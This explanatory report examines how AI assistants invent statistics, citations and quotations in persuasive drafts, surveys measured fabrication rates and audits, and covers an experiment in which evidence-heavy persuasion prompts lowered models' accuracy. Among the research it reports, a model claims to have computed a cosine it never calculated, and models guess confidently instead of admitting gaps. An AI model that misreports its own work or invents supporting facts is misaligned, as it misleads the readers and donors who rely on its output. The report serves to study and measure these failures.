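# Invented Figures and Sources in AI-Drafted Persuasive Writing

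## What an invented figure is and how it enters a draft

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini draft pitches, opinion pieces, fundraising appeals and research summaries for people who want to persuade. Some of these drafts contain statistics, references or quotations that nobody can trace. Researchers call this problem *hallucination*, meaning a plausible falsehood in the output of a language model, the kind of AI system behind these assistants. An *invented figure* is a number, result or statistic that no source supports, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

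In a made-up example, the owner of Crumb, an app that helps small bakeries waste less bread, asks an assistant for a compelling one-page pitch and supplies no data. The second sentence of the draft reads, "Independent bakeries throw away 23.4% of what they bake, according to a 2023 report by the Northfield Food Institute." The sentence includes a decimal point, a year and a named institute, although the owner never mentioned a report and the assistant never looked for one.

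### Five kinds of error

If no study arrived at 23.4%, the number is an invented figure, even if the draft credits it to an institute. If the institute exists and published a report that year, but the report doesn't contain the number, the draft has a *misattributed figure*, a number credited to a real source that does not contain it. The number may still be genuine; perhaps a trade magazine once printed it about supermarket bakeries. A reader who searched only for the number would then find it and be reassured, and would discover the error only by opening the report.

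A draft contains a *fabricated citation* when it refers to a work that does not exist. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Three chatbots, none of which searched the web, were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles and three different years, and DeepSeek placed the degree at Harvard. Llama's title, "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", sounds plausible, but the thesis Kalai wrote at Carnegie Mellon in 2001 is called *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*.

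An *overstated result* has a real source but claims far more than the source supports. Suppose Crumb ran a one-month trial in four bakeries and waste fell in three. A draft that calls the app "proven to cut waste" would be overstating that result.

The remaining kind is an endorsement or quotation that nobody gave, such as a warm sentence about Crumb attributed to a named head baker in Leeds who never said it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) mentions a real case in which the AI search service Perplexity attributed fabricated reviews to named medical doctors. This kind of error also harms the person whose name is used.

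A checker often cannot tell at first which of these is on the page, but can establish in a minute whether a number appears in the material the assistant was working from. If it does not, it is an *unsupported figure*. This is a weaker charge than calling it invented, because the number may still be true. Bakeries, for example, may really throw away 23.4%.

An invented figure differs from an ordinary error, which can be traced to a source. Someone might read 14% and type 41%, or mistake a 2013 figure for a 2023 one, and whoever finds the original can see what went wrong. An invented figure has no original, so searching for it can take an afternoon.

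A pitch can also mislead using only true statements, for instance by describing the one bakery where waste halved and leaving out the one where it rose. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this pragmatic distortion in *From Hallucination to Scheming*. They reviewed 50 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) related to misleading output. All 50 tested for fabrication, but only three touched on pragmatic distortion, none as its main subject. A good score on a hallucination benchmark is therefore little evidence that a model avoids cherry-picking or milder overstatement.

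Lying is different again, because it requires intent. Shi and colleagues use "deception" more broadly, for any output that systematically produces false beliefs, including a citation hallucinated as a side effect of training. They reserve "strategic deception" for cases with evidence that a system has an objective, represents a false belief in the reader as serving that objective, and selects its output on that basis. Nothing in the Crumb draft is evidence of that. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, likewise separates hallucination from human misinformation because no belief or communicative goal lies behind it. A closer word may be "bullshitting", or producing an answer with no regard to whether it is true, which Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. When Anthropic's researchers gave its model Claude a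 cosine too hard for it to compute easily, Claude sometimes returned an answer along with a claim to have calculated it, but the researchers found no trace of a calculation in its internal activity. The owner of Crumb, however, would be lying if they sent the pitch knowing that there is no report.

### How the number gets into the sentence

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. It uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next piece; the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The model acquires those probabilities in *pretraining*, when its developers adjust it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, points out that this writing provides examples of fluent language but no labels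 for true and false.

In the Crumb sentence, the opening is "Independent bakeries throw away". Business prose very often continues such a phrase with a quantity, so digits become likely, followed by a percent sign. Then comes "according to a 2023 report by the", which only the name of an organisation can fluently follow. Sometimes a model has learned a famous statistic together with its source and reproduces both correctly. When it hasn't, the same process still produces a number and a name, but the number need not have come from the named organisation. Models can plan ahead (Anthropic's researchers observed Claude choosing a rhyme before starting the line), but planning to write a number is different from looking one up.

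A small and rather specialised experiment suggests that the form of a text can lead a model to invent a figure. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) took a small open model, Mistral-7B, and trained it further on about 1,000 examples written in the style of financial reports. They then had it summarise 120 passages that contained no absolute amounts. The retrained model put a currency figure into 116 of the summaries, while the original model did so in one. Across the full set of 240 passages, "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the retrained model's summaries, whatever company the passage described. After extra training on financial questions and arithmetic, the share of summaries with an ungrounded currency figure rose from 82.5% to 90.8% across the full set.

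The untouched model's restraint shows that a gap where a number would fit does not by itself make a model invent one. The retrained model learned to fill the gap from text in which it is always filled. A general assistant has had much broader training than Li and Liu's model, so the 97% should not be applied to it. The same mechanism plausibly applies, though, since that gap is also usually filled in pitches and appeals.

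Anthropic's researchers studied the internal mechanism behind this failure in a model called Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a circuit, active by default, that makes the model decline to answer for lack of information. When a question names something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, another internal feature switches that circuit off. When asked about an unknown name, "Michael Batkin", the model declines. By artificially activating the "known answer" feature, the researchers got the model to answer that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur naturally when a name is familiar but the model has little other information about it. The familiarity suppresses the refusal, and the model produces a plausible answer instead. The researchers' examples are people, and they say their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. But if the same thing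 happens with well-known research firms, a famous name in a citation is no evidence that the figure is real.

### Why training preserves the guess

None of this explains why models still invent figures even though developers work hard to prevent it. Kalai and colleagues offer a two-part explanation.

The argument about pretraining is statistical. Any language model can be used to sort a set of statements, half valid and half errors, by accepting those to which it gives high probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least roughly twice its error rate on this sorting task, minus some correction terms that are usually small. So a pretrained model will generate false statements wherever valid and invalid ones are hard to tell apart. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the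 birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. The amount of bread that independent bakeries waste looks much more like a birthday than a spelling, because no pattern predicts it and few people have ever published it.

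After pretraining, developers train the model further to be useful and accurate, which should teach it to say "I don't know". The second part of the argument is that the field's scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* points for guessing and zero for abstaining, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero, even at 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

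Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1−*t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1−*p*)·*t*/(1−*t*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a guess with a 50% chance of being right loses four on average.

How good is the argument? The arithmetic is beyond dispute. That scoring rules are what keep hallucination alive is a claim about the industry, and the evidence for it is thinner. OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

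| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher than the newer model on accuracy but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers, a difference the accuracy score hides. The two models differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of scoring. Developers can also train against a better scoring rule than the public leaderboards use, and the newer model's figures suggest that OpenAI did something like this.

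An assistant writing a pitch can leave a number out more easily than one answering an exam question. Nobody asked it what share of bread goes to waste, and the sentence would have worked without the figure. Training on human ratings may matter more for this sort of writing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can earn more reward than an honest gap. Asking for persuasion adds to the pressure to invent a figure.

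Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites both the account by Kalai and colleagues and a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply to such claims that a system with a fixed list of answers and a calculator never hallucinates if it says "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between the model and the correct answer as hallucination. By that definition "I don't know" would presumably count too, although an admitted gap is not a problem for someone checking a pitch.

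### What search and supplied documents change

Most assistants can now search the web, so a number can come from a page the assistant actually opened, and the reader can follow a link to check it. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination, but add that the incentive to guess remains when the search finds no firm answer.

The remaining cases are harder to spot because they come with a link. Sometimes the link leads nowhere. Rao and colleagues tested the web addresses cited by ten search-equipped models and research agents and found that, depending on the system, 3–13% were dead and absent from the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. Most of these addresses probably never existed, though the archive has gaps, so a few may have been real. Software can easily catch this failure. When the researchers gave three models a link-checking tool, dead links fell to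 less than 1% of those cited.

A citation can link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports and then compared each claim with the page cited for it. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39–77% of cases, depending on the model. Those support rates are probably somewhat low because the grading was strict. The judge, a language model that the researchers calibrated by hand, marked uncertain cases as failures, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it. Even so, the gap between working links and supported claims is too wide for the grading alone to explain.

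When Onweller and colleagues let agents search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. That explanation is still a guess, since they tested only two models, but the drop is reason enough not to treat a long list of links as a sign of care.

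Sometimes a source exists and supports the claim but is itself wrong. Shao describes how Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, accurately repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

Giving the model the source documents removes some of these risks. The owner of Crumb could paste in the trial results, ask for a pitch based only on those, and check the draft against that closed set of numbers. But Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, warns that a model given the right data may cite the correct dataset and still print the wrong value, and gives the hypothetical example of 6% for Philippine growth in 2024 where the World Bank's figure is 5.7%. When the passages given to Li and Liu's retrained model contained amounts, 69% of its summaries still had currency figures from outside those passages. If the trial results don't include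 the size of the bakery market, and the pitch has a paragraph where that figure usually goes, the model is again working under the conditions that produced 23.4%.

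## How often AI drafts contain invented sources and figures

Published estimates of how often language models invent a reference range from 0.6% to 98.4%. The two extremes come from different models and different requests, so anyone judging the risk in a particular pitch needs to find the measurement made under the most similar conditions. Almost all the estimates concern citations, because software can check whether a cited work exists by searching a database, and there is no comparable database for checking most statistics.

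### What a rate counts

Suppose an assistant gets 2% of its checkable claims wrong, and someone uses it to write documents with 20 claims each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 claims in a document are right is 0.98^20, or about 0.67, so about 33% of the documents contain at least one error. The company selling the assistant can therefore truthfully advertise 98% accuracy even if an editor finds errors in a third of the documents.

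The same calculation gives the share of documents with at least one error for other rates and lengths:

| Share of claims that are wrong | 5 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |

All of this assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one claim doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the next. Real errors probably cluster, because a draft may take several figures from one invented report. If 2% of claims are wrong and each document contains 20 claims, there are 0.4 errors per document on average. At that same rate, 40% of documents would contain an error if none had more than one, but only 2% would if every claim in the affected documents were wrong.

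The measured rate also depends on how a study defines an error. Nature (2026) reported on a citation that alarmed the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. Its title resembled that of a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) that he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. But the citation named Nature as the journal, and its DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) did not lead to the preprint. One researcher might count this as a fabricated citation, since no such article appeared in Nature, while another might count it as a real work cited with wrong details. Several of the largest studies check only whether the title exists, so whether they would count this citation as fabricated depends on how closely the two titles match.

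### Models tested on their own

Some of the earliest figures come from Walters and Wilder (2023), who searched for each reference in a set of short literature reviews written by ChatGPT. They found that 55% of the references were fake when ChatGPT used GPT-3.5. With GPT-4 the share was 18%, as Naboulsi notes in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026).

In JMIR Mental Health, Linardon and colleagues (2025) reported testing a later model, GPT-4o, on mental health research. About 20% of the 176 references GPT-4o supplied were fabricated. At that rate, a pitch with three references has a 49% chance of containing at least one fake (1 − 0.8³).

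The 20% figure may not apply to other subjects, however. *New sources of inaccuracy?* cites a 2025 study by Volk and colleagues in which ChatGPT answered questions on scientific topics with a broad, established consensus, and only 0.6% of its references were hallucinated. One would expect this from Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts, because the landmark papers on a settled question appear in thousands of reference lists, so a model has seen them many times.

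GPT-4o is now an old model. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader and more recent test, covering models released between March 2023 and May 2026. The researchers took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. They used software to look for every title in four bibliographic indexes and reviewed the near-matches by hand. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no indexed paper. Among the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Ministral 3B, a very small model, had the highest rate, at 98.4%.

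The lowest fabrication rate was 10.2% of all responses, for Claude Opus 4.8, but that model declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses. When it did answer, 21.3% of its responses were fabricated. The first rate estimates how often a request will produce a fake reference, while the second estimates how likely it is that a reference the model has already given is fake. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that almost never declined, gave fabricated references in 13.0% of its responses, so it did worse than Opus 4.8 across all responses but better when refusals are excluded.

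A reference to a real paper can still contain errors. Topaz and colleagues called a reference verifiable if its title matched a real paper and at least one identifier led to that paper. Among verifiable references, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. Typically the model gave the correct first author and made up the rest. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, got every field right in only 54.6% of its responses.

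Two months after that test appeared, Retraction Watch, a site that tracks errors and misconduct in research, headed its *Weekend reads* (2026) of 28 November "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The headline most likely refers to *The shelf life of LLM findings*, in which the Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models, including the 55% from Walters and Wilder, on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. When Queen and Zou sent the original prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, fabricated citations were rare, though some of the other models still produced them.

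That is a large improvement, but more limited than the headline implies. Queen and Zou class a finding as "expired" when the fitted trend across models falls to a fifth or less of the original effect. If the effect is simply the share of fake references, a fifth of the original 55% is 11%, so the finding could expire with about one reference in nine still fake, and individual models could do worse. Queen and Zou also class hallucination in niche domains as only "weakened", and many pitches are about niche domains.

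Fabricated references were rare in one test but made up a third of the 2026 models' responses in another, partly because Queen and Zou's panel includes newer models and partly because the tasks differ. A model writing a literature review can keep to works it can cite accurately, whereas the models in the biomedical test had to supply one particular missing reference. For 50 of the 69 passages, that reference was one that Topaz and colleagues had earlier identified as fabricated, so there was no original to recover, although some other real paper might have fitted.

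Someone polishing a persuasive text often asks the assistant for a source to support a sentence that is already written and sounds good. This resembles the task those gap-filling models were given. Queen and Zou's result is good evidence about open requests for a literature review, but much weaker evidence about requests like this.

Not everyone uses the newest model. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that hallucination rates of free and low-cost models are likely not improving in legal contexts. A volunteer writing a charity's appeal is perhaps more likely to use one of these models than a flagship model.

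Asking for citations can also raise the rate of fabrication. Naboulsi put 900 questions about case law, science and medicine to 12 versions of openly released models, with and without a request for citations. The request sharply raised fabrication in versions that had been further trained to act as assistants, but not in the raw versions, and the two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. To test whether longer answers, which leave more room for mistakes, explained the increase, Naboulsi also asked for longer answers without mentioning citations. The request for citations still had the larger effect, by 28.4 points in a corrected analysis and 12.6 in the one registered in advance. For a third of the questions no correct citation exists, so any citation counted as a fake, and the models were smaller than the leading commercial ones. The size of the increase is therefore a poor guide to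 how a commercial assistant would behave, though the direction may well be the same.

Models invent references far less often when they pick them from a list than when they recall them. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose about ten references each time from records the researchers supplied. In the first round, the share of citations that matched none of the records was at most 1.2% for any model, and 0.36% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model. These figures measure only whether the cited work was on the list. A real source on the right topic may still not support the sentence that cites it, as Onweller and colleagues found with web pages.

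### Invented references in published research

Audits of published papers, unlike these tests of models, show how often invented sources get past the people who use AI. In May 2026 Maxim Topaz, who also led the 26-model test, and several colleagues published an audit in The Lancet of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share of papers citing a work that doesn't exist rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

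Fortune (2026) reports more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 3,000 papers, out of 97 million references in all. That is about one reference in 24,000, or one paper in 830 over the whole period. A headline could accurately use either rate, or the one in 277. Both outlets also mention a 12-fold increase, but the share of affected papers rose only about tenfold, from one in 2,828 to one in 277. The 12-fold figure presumably counts fabricated references, which would mean that affected papers now contain more of them on average.

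The audit's software searched four databases for each reference and classed it as fabricated if none of them had it. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* puts the software's precision at 91%, so about nine in every hundred references it flagged were not fabrications. According to the audit, fabricated references come from deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell ready-made papers, as well as from language models.

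Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, counted in another way. They searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and measured the share that matched nothing. Some real references never match, because the formatting is garbled or the source is obscure, so a missing match proves little about any single reference. Zhao and colleagues treated the unmatched share before language models came into wide use as the normal level of such failures, and attributed the later excess to hallucination. Epidemiologists estimate the toll of a heatwave in much the same way, by comparing deaths with the usual number for the season, without knowing which deaths the heat caused. These are the estimates for August 2025:

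| Collection | Hallucinated share of references | Hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN (preprints in social science, law and the humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| bioRxiv (preprints in biology) | 0.21% | 478 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, but PubMed Central has more than ten times as many hallucinated references because it is much larger. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections together gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Their data end in August, so the estimate depends on the trend having continued through December.

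The two audits' estimates for biomedicine differ by a factor of about 45. The PubMed Central papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% comes to roughly 14 hallucinated references per 100 papers. In the Lancet audit, one paper in 458 had any in 2025. At the audit's average of about 1.4 per affected paper, that comes to about 0.3 per 100 papers.

Differences in method must explain much of this gap. The Lancet audit counts only references that its software can pick out individually, after filters meant to prevent false alarms, so it will miss many invented ones. The excess method also counts anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022. Zhao and colleagues call their figure a likely lower bound because they count only invented titles and allow for misspellings, but that holds only if nothing besides hallucination raised the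 unmatched share. The true figure may lie between the two. The increase is much more certain than the level, since both teams found a steep rise starting around mid-2024.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the rise is mostly spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few terrible ones. In all four collections, the number of papers in which up to a tenth of the references fail to match grew much faster than the number in which half or more do. Finding that 29 references in a list are real therefore gives little assurance that the thirtieth is. Papers by single authors and small teams had markedly higher rates of unmatched references than those by large teams, perhaps because fewer people looked at the list.

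In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) checked suspicious references by hand. They called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches failed to find the work and the entry contained demonstrably false details. At the Technical Symposium, a computing education conference, they found three hallucinated references in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one. These counts are too small to support a growth rate. Denny and colleagues also cite Sakai and colleagues, who found hallucinated references in 20 papers at language-technology conferences in 2024 and in 275 a year later.

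### Why totals rise while models improve

Retraction Watch published the one-in-277 story in May and the "thing of the past" headline in November, and both can be right. The share of fake references in print depends on how many references come from AI, how many of those are fake, and how many of the fakes nobody catches. Suppose AI supplies 1% of references one year, and half of those are fake. A few years later it supplies 30%, and 5% of those are fake. The fake rate among AI-supplied references has fallen by 90%, but fakes have tripled as a share of all references, from 0.5% to 1.5%.

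The total then grows with the volume of writing. Denny and colleagues found that both the number of computing education papers and the length of their reference lists have increased. Publication delays also add to the total, since a paper published in early 2026 may contain references collected in 2024 with a model from that year.

Zhao and colleagues found that invented references began their steepest climb about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, although people were already using language models to polish their prose in early 2023. They suggest that the later rise may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which find and insert citations automatically. If so, these tools may also have greatly increased the number of citations that no human chose, even though they make each citation less likely to be fake.

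Many people don't check their references. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they copy and paste BibTeX entries, the ready-formatted references used in scientific typesetting, without checking them. The sample is small, and researchers have a strong professional norm of checking sources.

### What an audit of newspapers found

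Newspaper articles are closer to persuasive writing than biomedical papers are. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. They ran each article through Pangram, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI text, about 9.1% in all.

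AI use varied widely. The share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was higher for weather, technology and health than for war or crime. Russell and colleagues also tracked ten veteran reporters who had several flagged articles. Their AI use rose from about zero before 2023 to an average of over 40% of their articles in 2025.

A weather report can be both automated and correct, so none of this shows how many of the articles were wrong. Russell and colleagues also looked for hallucinated claims in news articles, and found at least one in 41 of 100 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written and in 5 of 100 that it had labelled as human.

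These would be rates per document. If each article had 20 checkable claims and errors were independent, finding at least one error in 40% of articles would mean that about 2.5% of claims were wrong, and finding one in 5% of articles would mean that about 0.26% were. A reader who saw only the 2.5% might think the AI articles were fairly reliable. With a sample of 100, the true share for AI-labelled articles could be anywhere from about 30% to 50% because of sampling error. The comparison also wouldn't show that AI caused the whole difference, because AI-written articles are more common at small papers, which may have fewer editors to catch mistakes of any kind.

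Russell and colleagues assembled a separate set of 44,803 opinion pieces from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, going back to August 2022. Pangram flagged AI use in 4.5% of the recent opinion pieces, compared with 0.7% of news articles that the same papers published in the same period. Many of the flagged pieces came from prominent guests, including senators, governors and chief executives. Across the full three years, Pangram flagged just under 1% of opinion pieces, nearly all of them as mixtures.

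An AI label on an op-ed doesn't measure its accuracy either. Errors may be rarer in these op-eds than in AI-written news at a small local paper, because the three national papers probably edit more carefully. But an author trying to win an argument has more use for a striking statistic than a reporter covering a council meeting, which would push the error rate up.

Readers mostly cannot adjust for the risk. Russell and colleagues examined 100 AI-flagged articles by hand and found that five disclosed the use of AI. Of the 100 outlets in the sample, 91 had no public policy on AI, seven allowed it under conditions and two banned it. The sample included only articles flagged as AI-generated, so it does not represent American newspapers as a whole.

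### Pitches, press releases and appeals

Nobody appears to have published a sound estimate of how often AI-drafted pitches, press releases or fundraising appeals contain invented figures. The evidence consists of scattered cases. Hale (2026) reports one in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*, a news story about the consultancy KPMG. The story includes a warning from GPTZero, a company that sells AI-text detection, that citation hallucinations are rising. The case shows that a large firm with a reputation to protect can publish a report containing AI hallucinations, but not how often this happens, because nobody checked a random sample of consultancy reports.

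Zhao and colleagues argue that the problem is probably worse outside science. Scientific papers go through editors and reviewers, and their references sit in searchable indexes, while policy memos and corporate reports have no comparable checks. This is a plausible reason to expect more errors to survive outside science, but it doesn't show how many a draft contains to begin with. A one-page pitch also has fewer places for a fabricated citation than a paper with 51 references.

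A pitch may instead contain figures with no source. If the sentence in the Crumb draft had read only "Independent bakeries throw away 23.4% of what they bake", without citing an institute or report, no audit of citations would have caught it. To measure such errors, researchers must trace each number by hand, and they can't collect most pitches because the documents are private.

An organisation that produces many of these texts can measure how often its own drafts contain invented sources and figures. It would take a random sample of drafts as the assistant wrote them, list every checkable claim, and try to trace each one to a source. It should record the number of claims and the number of documents, so that it can calculate the rate per claim and per document. Even if 50 randomly chosen drafts contain no invented figures, the true share of drafts with one could still be as high as about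 6%, by a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the sample size. For an office that sends out 1,000 appeals a year, that would be 60 appeals with an invented figure.

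## What changes when the request is to persuade

Most of the error rates above come from requests for references or literature reviews, but the owner of Crumb asked for a compelling pitch. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiment on how a request to persuade affects accuracy. They found that language models changed people's minds most when instructed to argue with facts and evidence, but that the same instructions made the most persuasive models markedly less accurate. Anyone who asks an assistant for a pitch "backed by hard data" is giving it a similar instruction.

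### How the experiment worked

Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK took part in three online studies. Each participant rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions on a scale from 0 to 100. One position was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants then chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no such conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

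For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose one of eight prompts, or sets of instructions, for the model. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The others each prescribed a method, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or "deep canvassing", which means drawing out the listener's views before arguing. The information prompt told the model to lead with data and research findings, focus on information the listener was unlikely to know, and cite specific studies and experts. It neither allowed the model to make anything up nor told it to check anything.

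The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call *information density*. In the version of the paper later published in Science, Hackenburg and colleagues list the counts for every prompt. These are from the third study, which used GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3:

| Prompt | Checkable claims per conversation | Persuasive effect compared with the basic prompt |
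|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +2.8 points |
| Debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Free choice of methods | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Social norms | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Basic | 4.3 | 0 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.5 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −1.8 |

Across all three studies, the information prompt moved opinion by 10.6 points and the basic prompt by 8.3, so asking for evidence made the models 27% more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the social norms prompt, which told the model to show that other people already agreed, produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt and was slightly less persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a much smaller effect than information density. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, puts the gain from personalisation at under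 one point.

### What happened to accuracy

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). They counted any claim rated above 50 as accurate, and 81% met that standard. Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 of the messages, and their ratings correlated well with the software's (0.84). However, all 198 messages came from a single version of GPT-4o, so it's less certain that the software's ratings are equally reliable for the other models.

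Accuracy differed greatly between prompts, which the 81% figure doesn't show. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under the other prompts, compared with 62% under the information prompt. The information prompt also raised the number of claims per conversation from fewer than ten to more than 25, so inaccurate claims rose from at most about two to more than nine. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. Because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, differences in topic or listener can't explain these drops. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o lost less accuracy under the information prompt, but it also gained less persuasiveness.

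An inaccurate claim could score below 50 without being invented, because the model may have exaggerated a real statistic, attached it to the wrong year or applied an American figure to Britain. Under the information prompt, 38% of GPT-4o's claims failed, but nobody measured what share of its figures were invented. A donor who repeats a false number from an appeal is equally wrong however the error arose.

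Using a newer model did not prevent inaccurate claims. In one of the studies, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI doesn't disclose what it changed between the two. In the open models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, accuracy also fell by 2.2 percentage points when a second model picked, from several candidate replies, the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

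### More claims, and more errors per claim

Hackenburg and colleagues also examined the effect of using every available means of persuasion at once. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of language model, prompt, training and personalisation. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average condition. They averaged 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6, 16.0% of them inaccurate.

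Multiplying the number of claims by the error rate gives roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims in one of the most persuasive conversations and 0.9 in an average one, a sevenfold increase. The two combinations that didn't occur show where the increase comes from:

| Inaccurate claims per conversation | If 16.0% are inaccurate | If 29.7% are inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| With 5.6 claims | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| With 22.1 claims | 3.5 | 6.6 |

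Most of the rise in errors comes from making more claims, and the rest from a higher error rate. The number of claims rose by a factor of 3.9 and the error rate by a factor of 1.9, which together multiplied the total by 7.3. Making more claims at the old error rate would have raised the total from 0.9 to 3.5, while the higher error rate on the old number of claims would have raised it only to 1.7.

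These totals are approximate. The version in Science has slightly different figures, 22.5 claims with 30.0% inaccurate, which gives 6.8 inaccurate claims. The average of 0.9 may also be a little low, because 19% of all the claims in the experiment were inaccurate. The 16% figure is lower probably because it is an average over conversations, and the conversations with the most claims had the most errors. Using 19% would give an average of 1.1 inaccurate claims per conversation, and the increase would still be about sixfold.

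Three things could explain the higher error rate. A model that makes five claims can use the five best-known facts on the subject, but a model that makes 22 must also use lesser-known ones. The information prompt also asked for facts that the listener was unlikely to know. Those tend to be rare facts, which, by Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays, a model will often get wrong. Finally, the prompt asked for specific studies, which resembles the request for citations that increased fabrication in Naboulsi's experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the prompt as a whole, so their results can't separate the effects of its parts.

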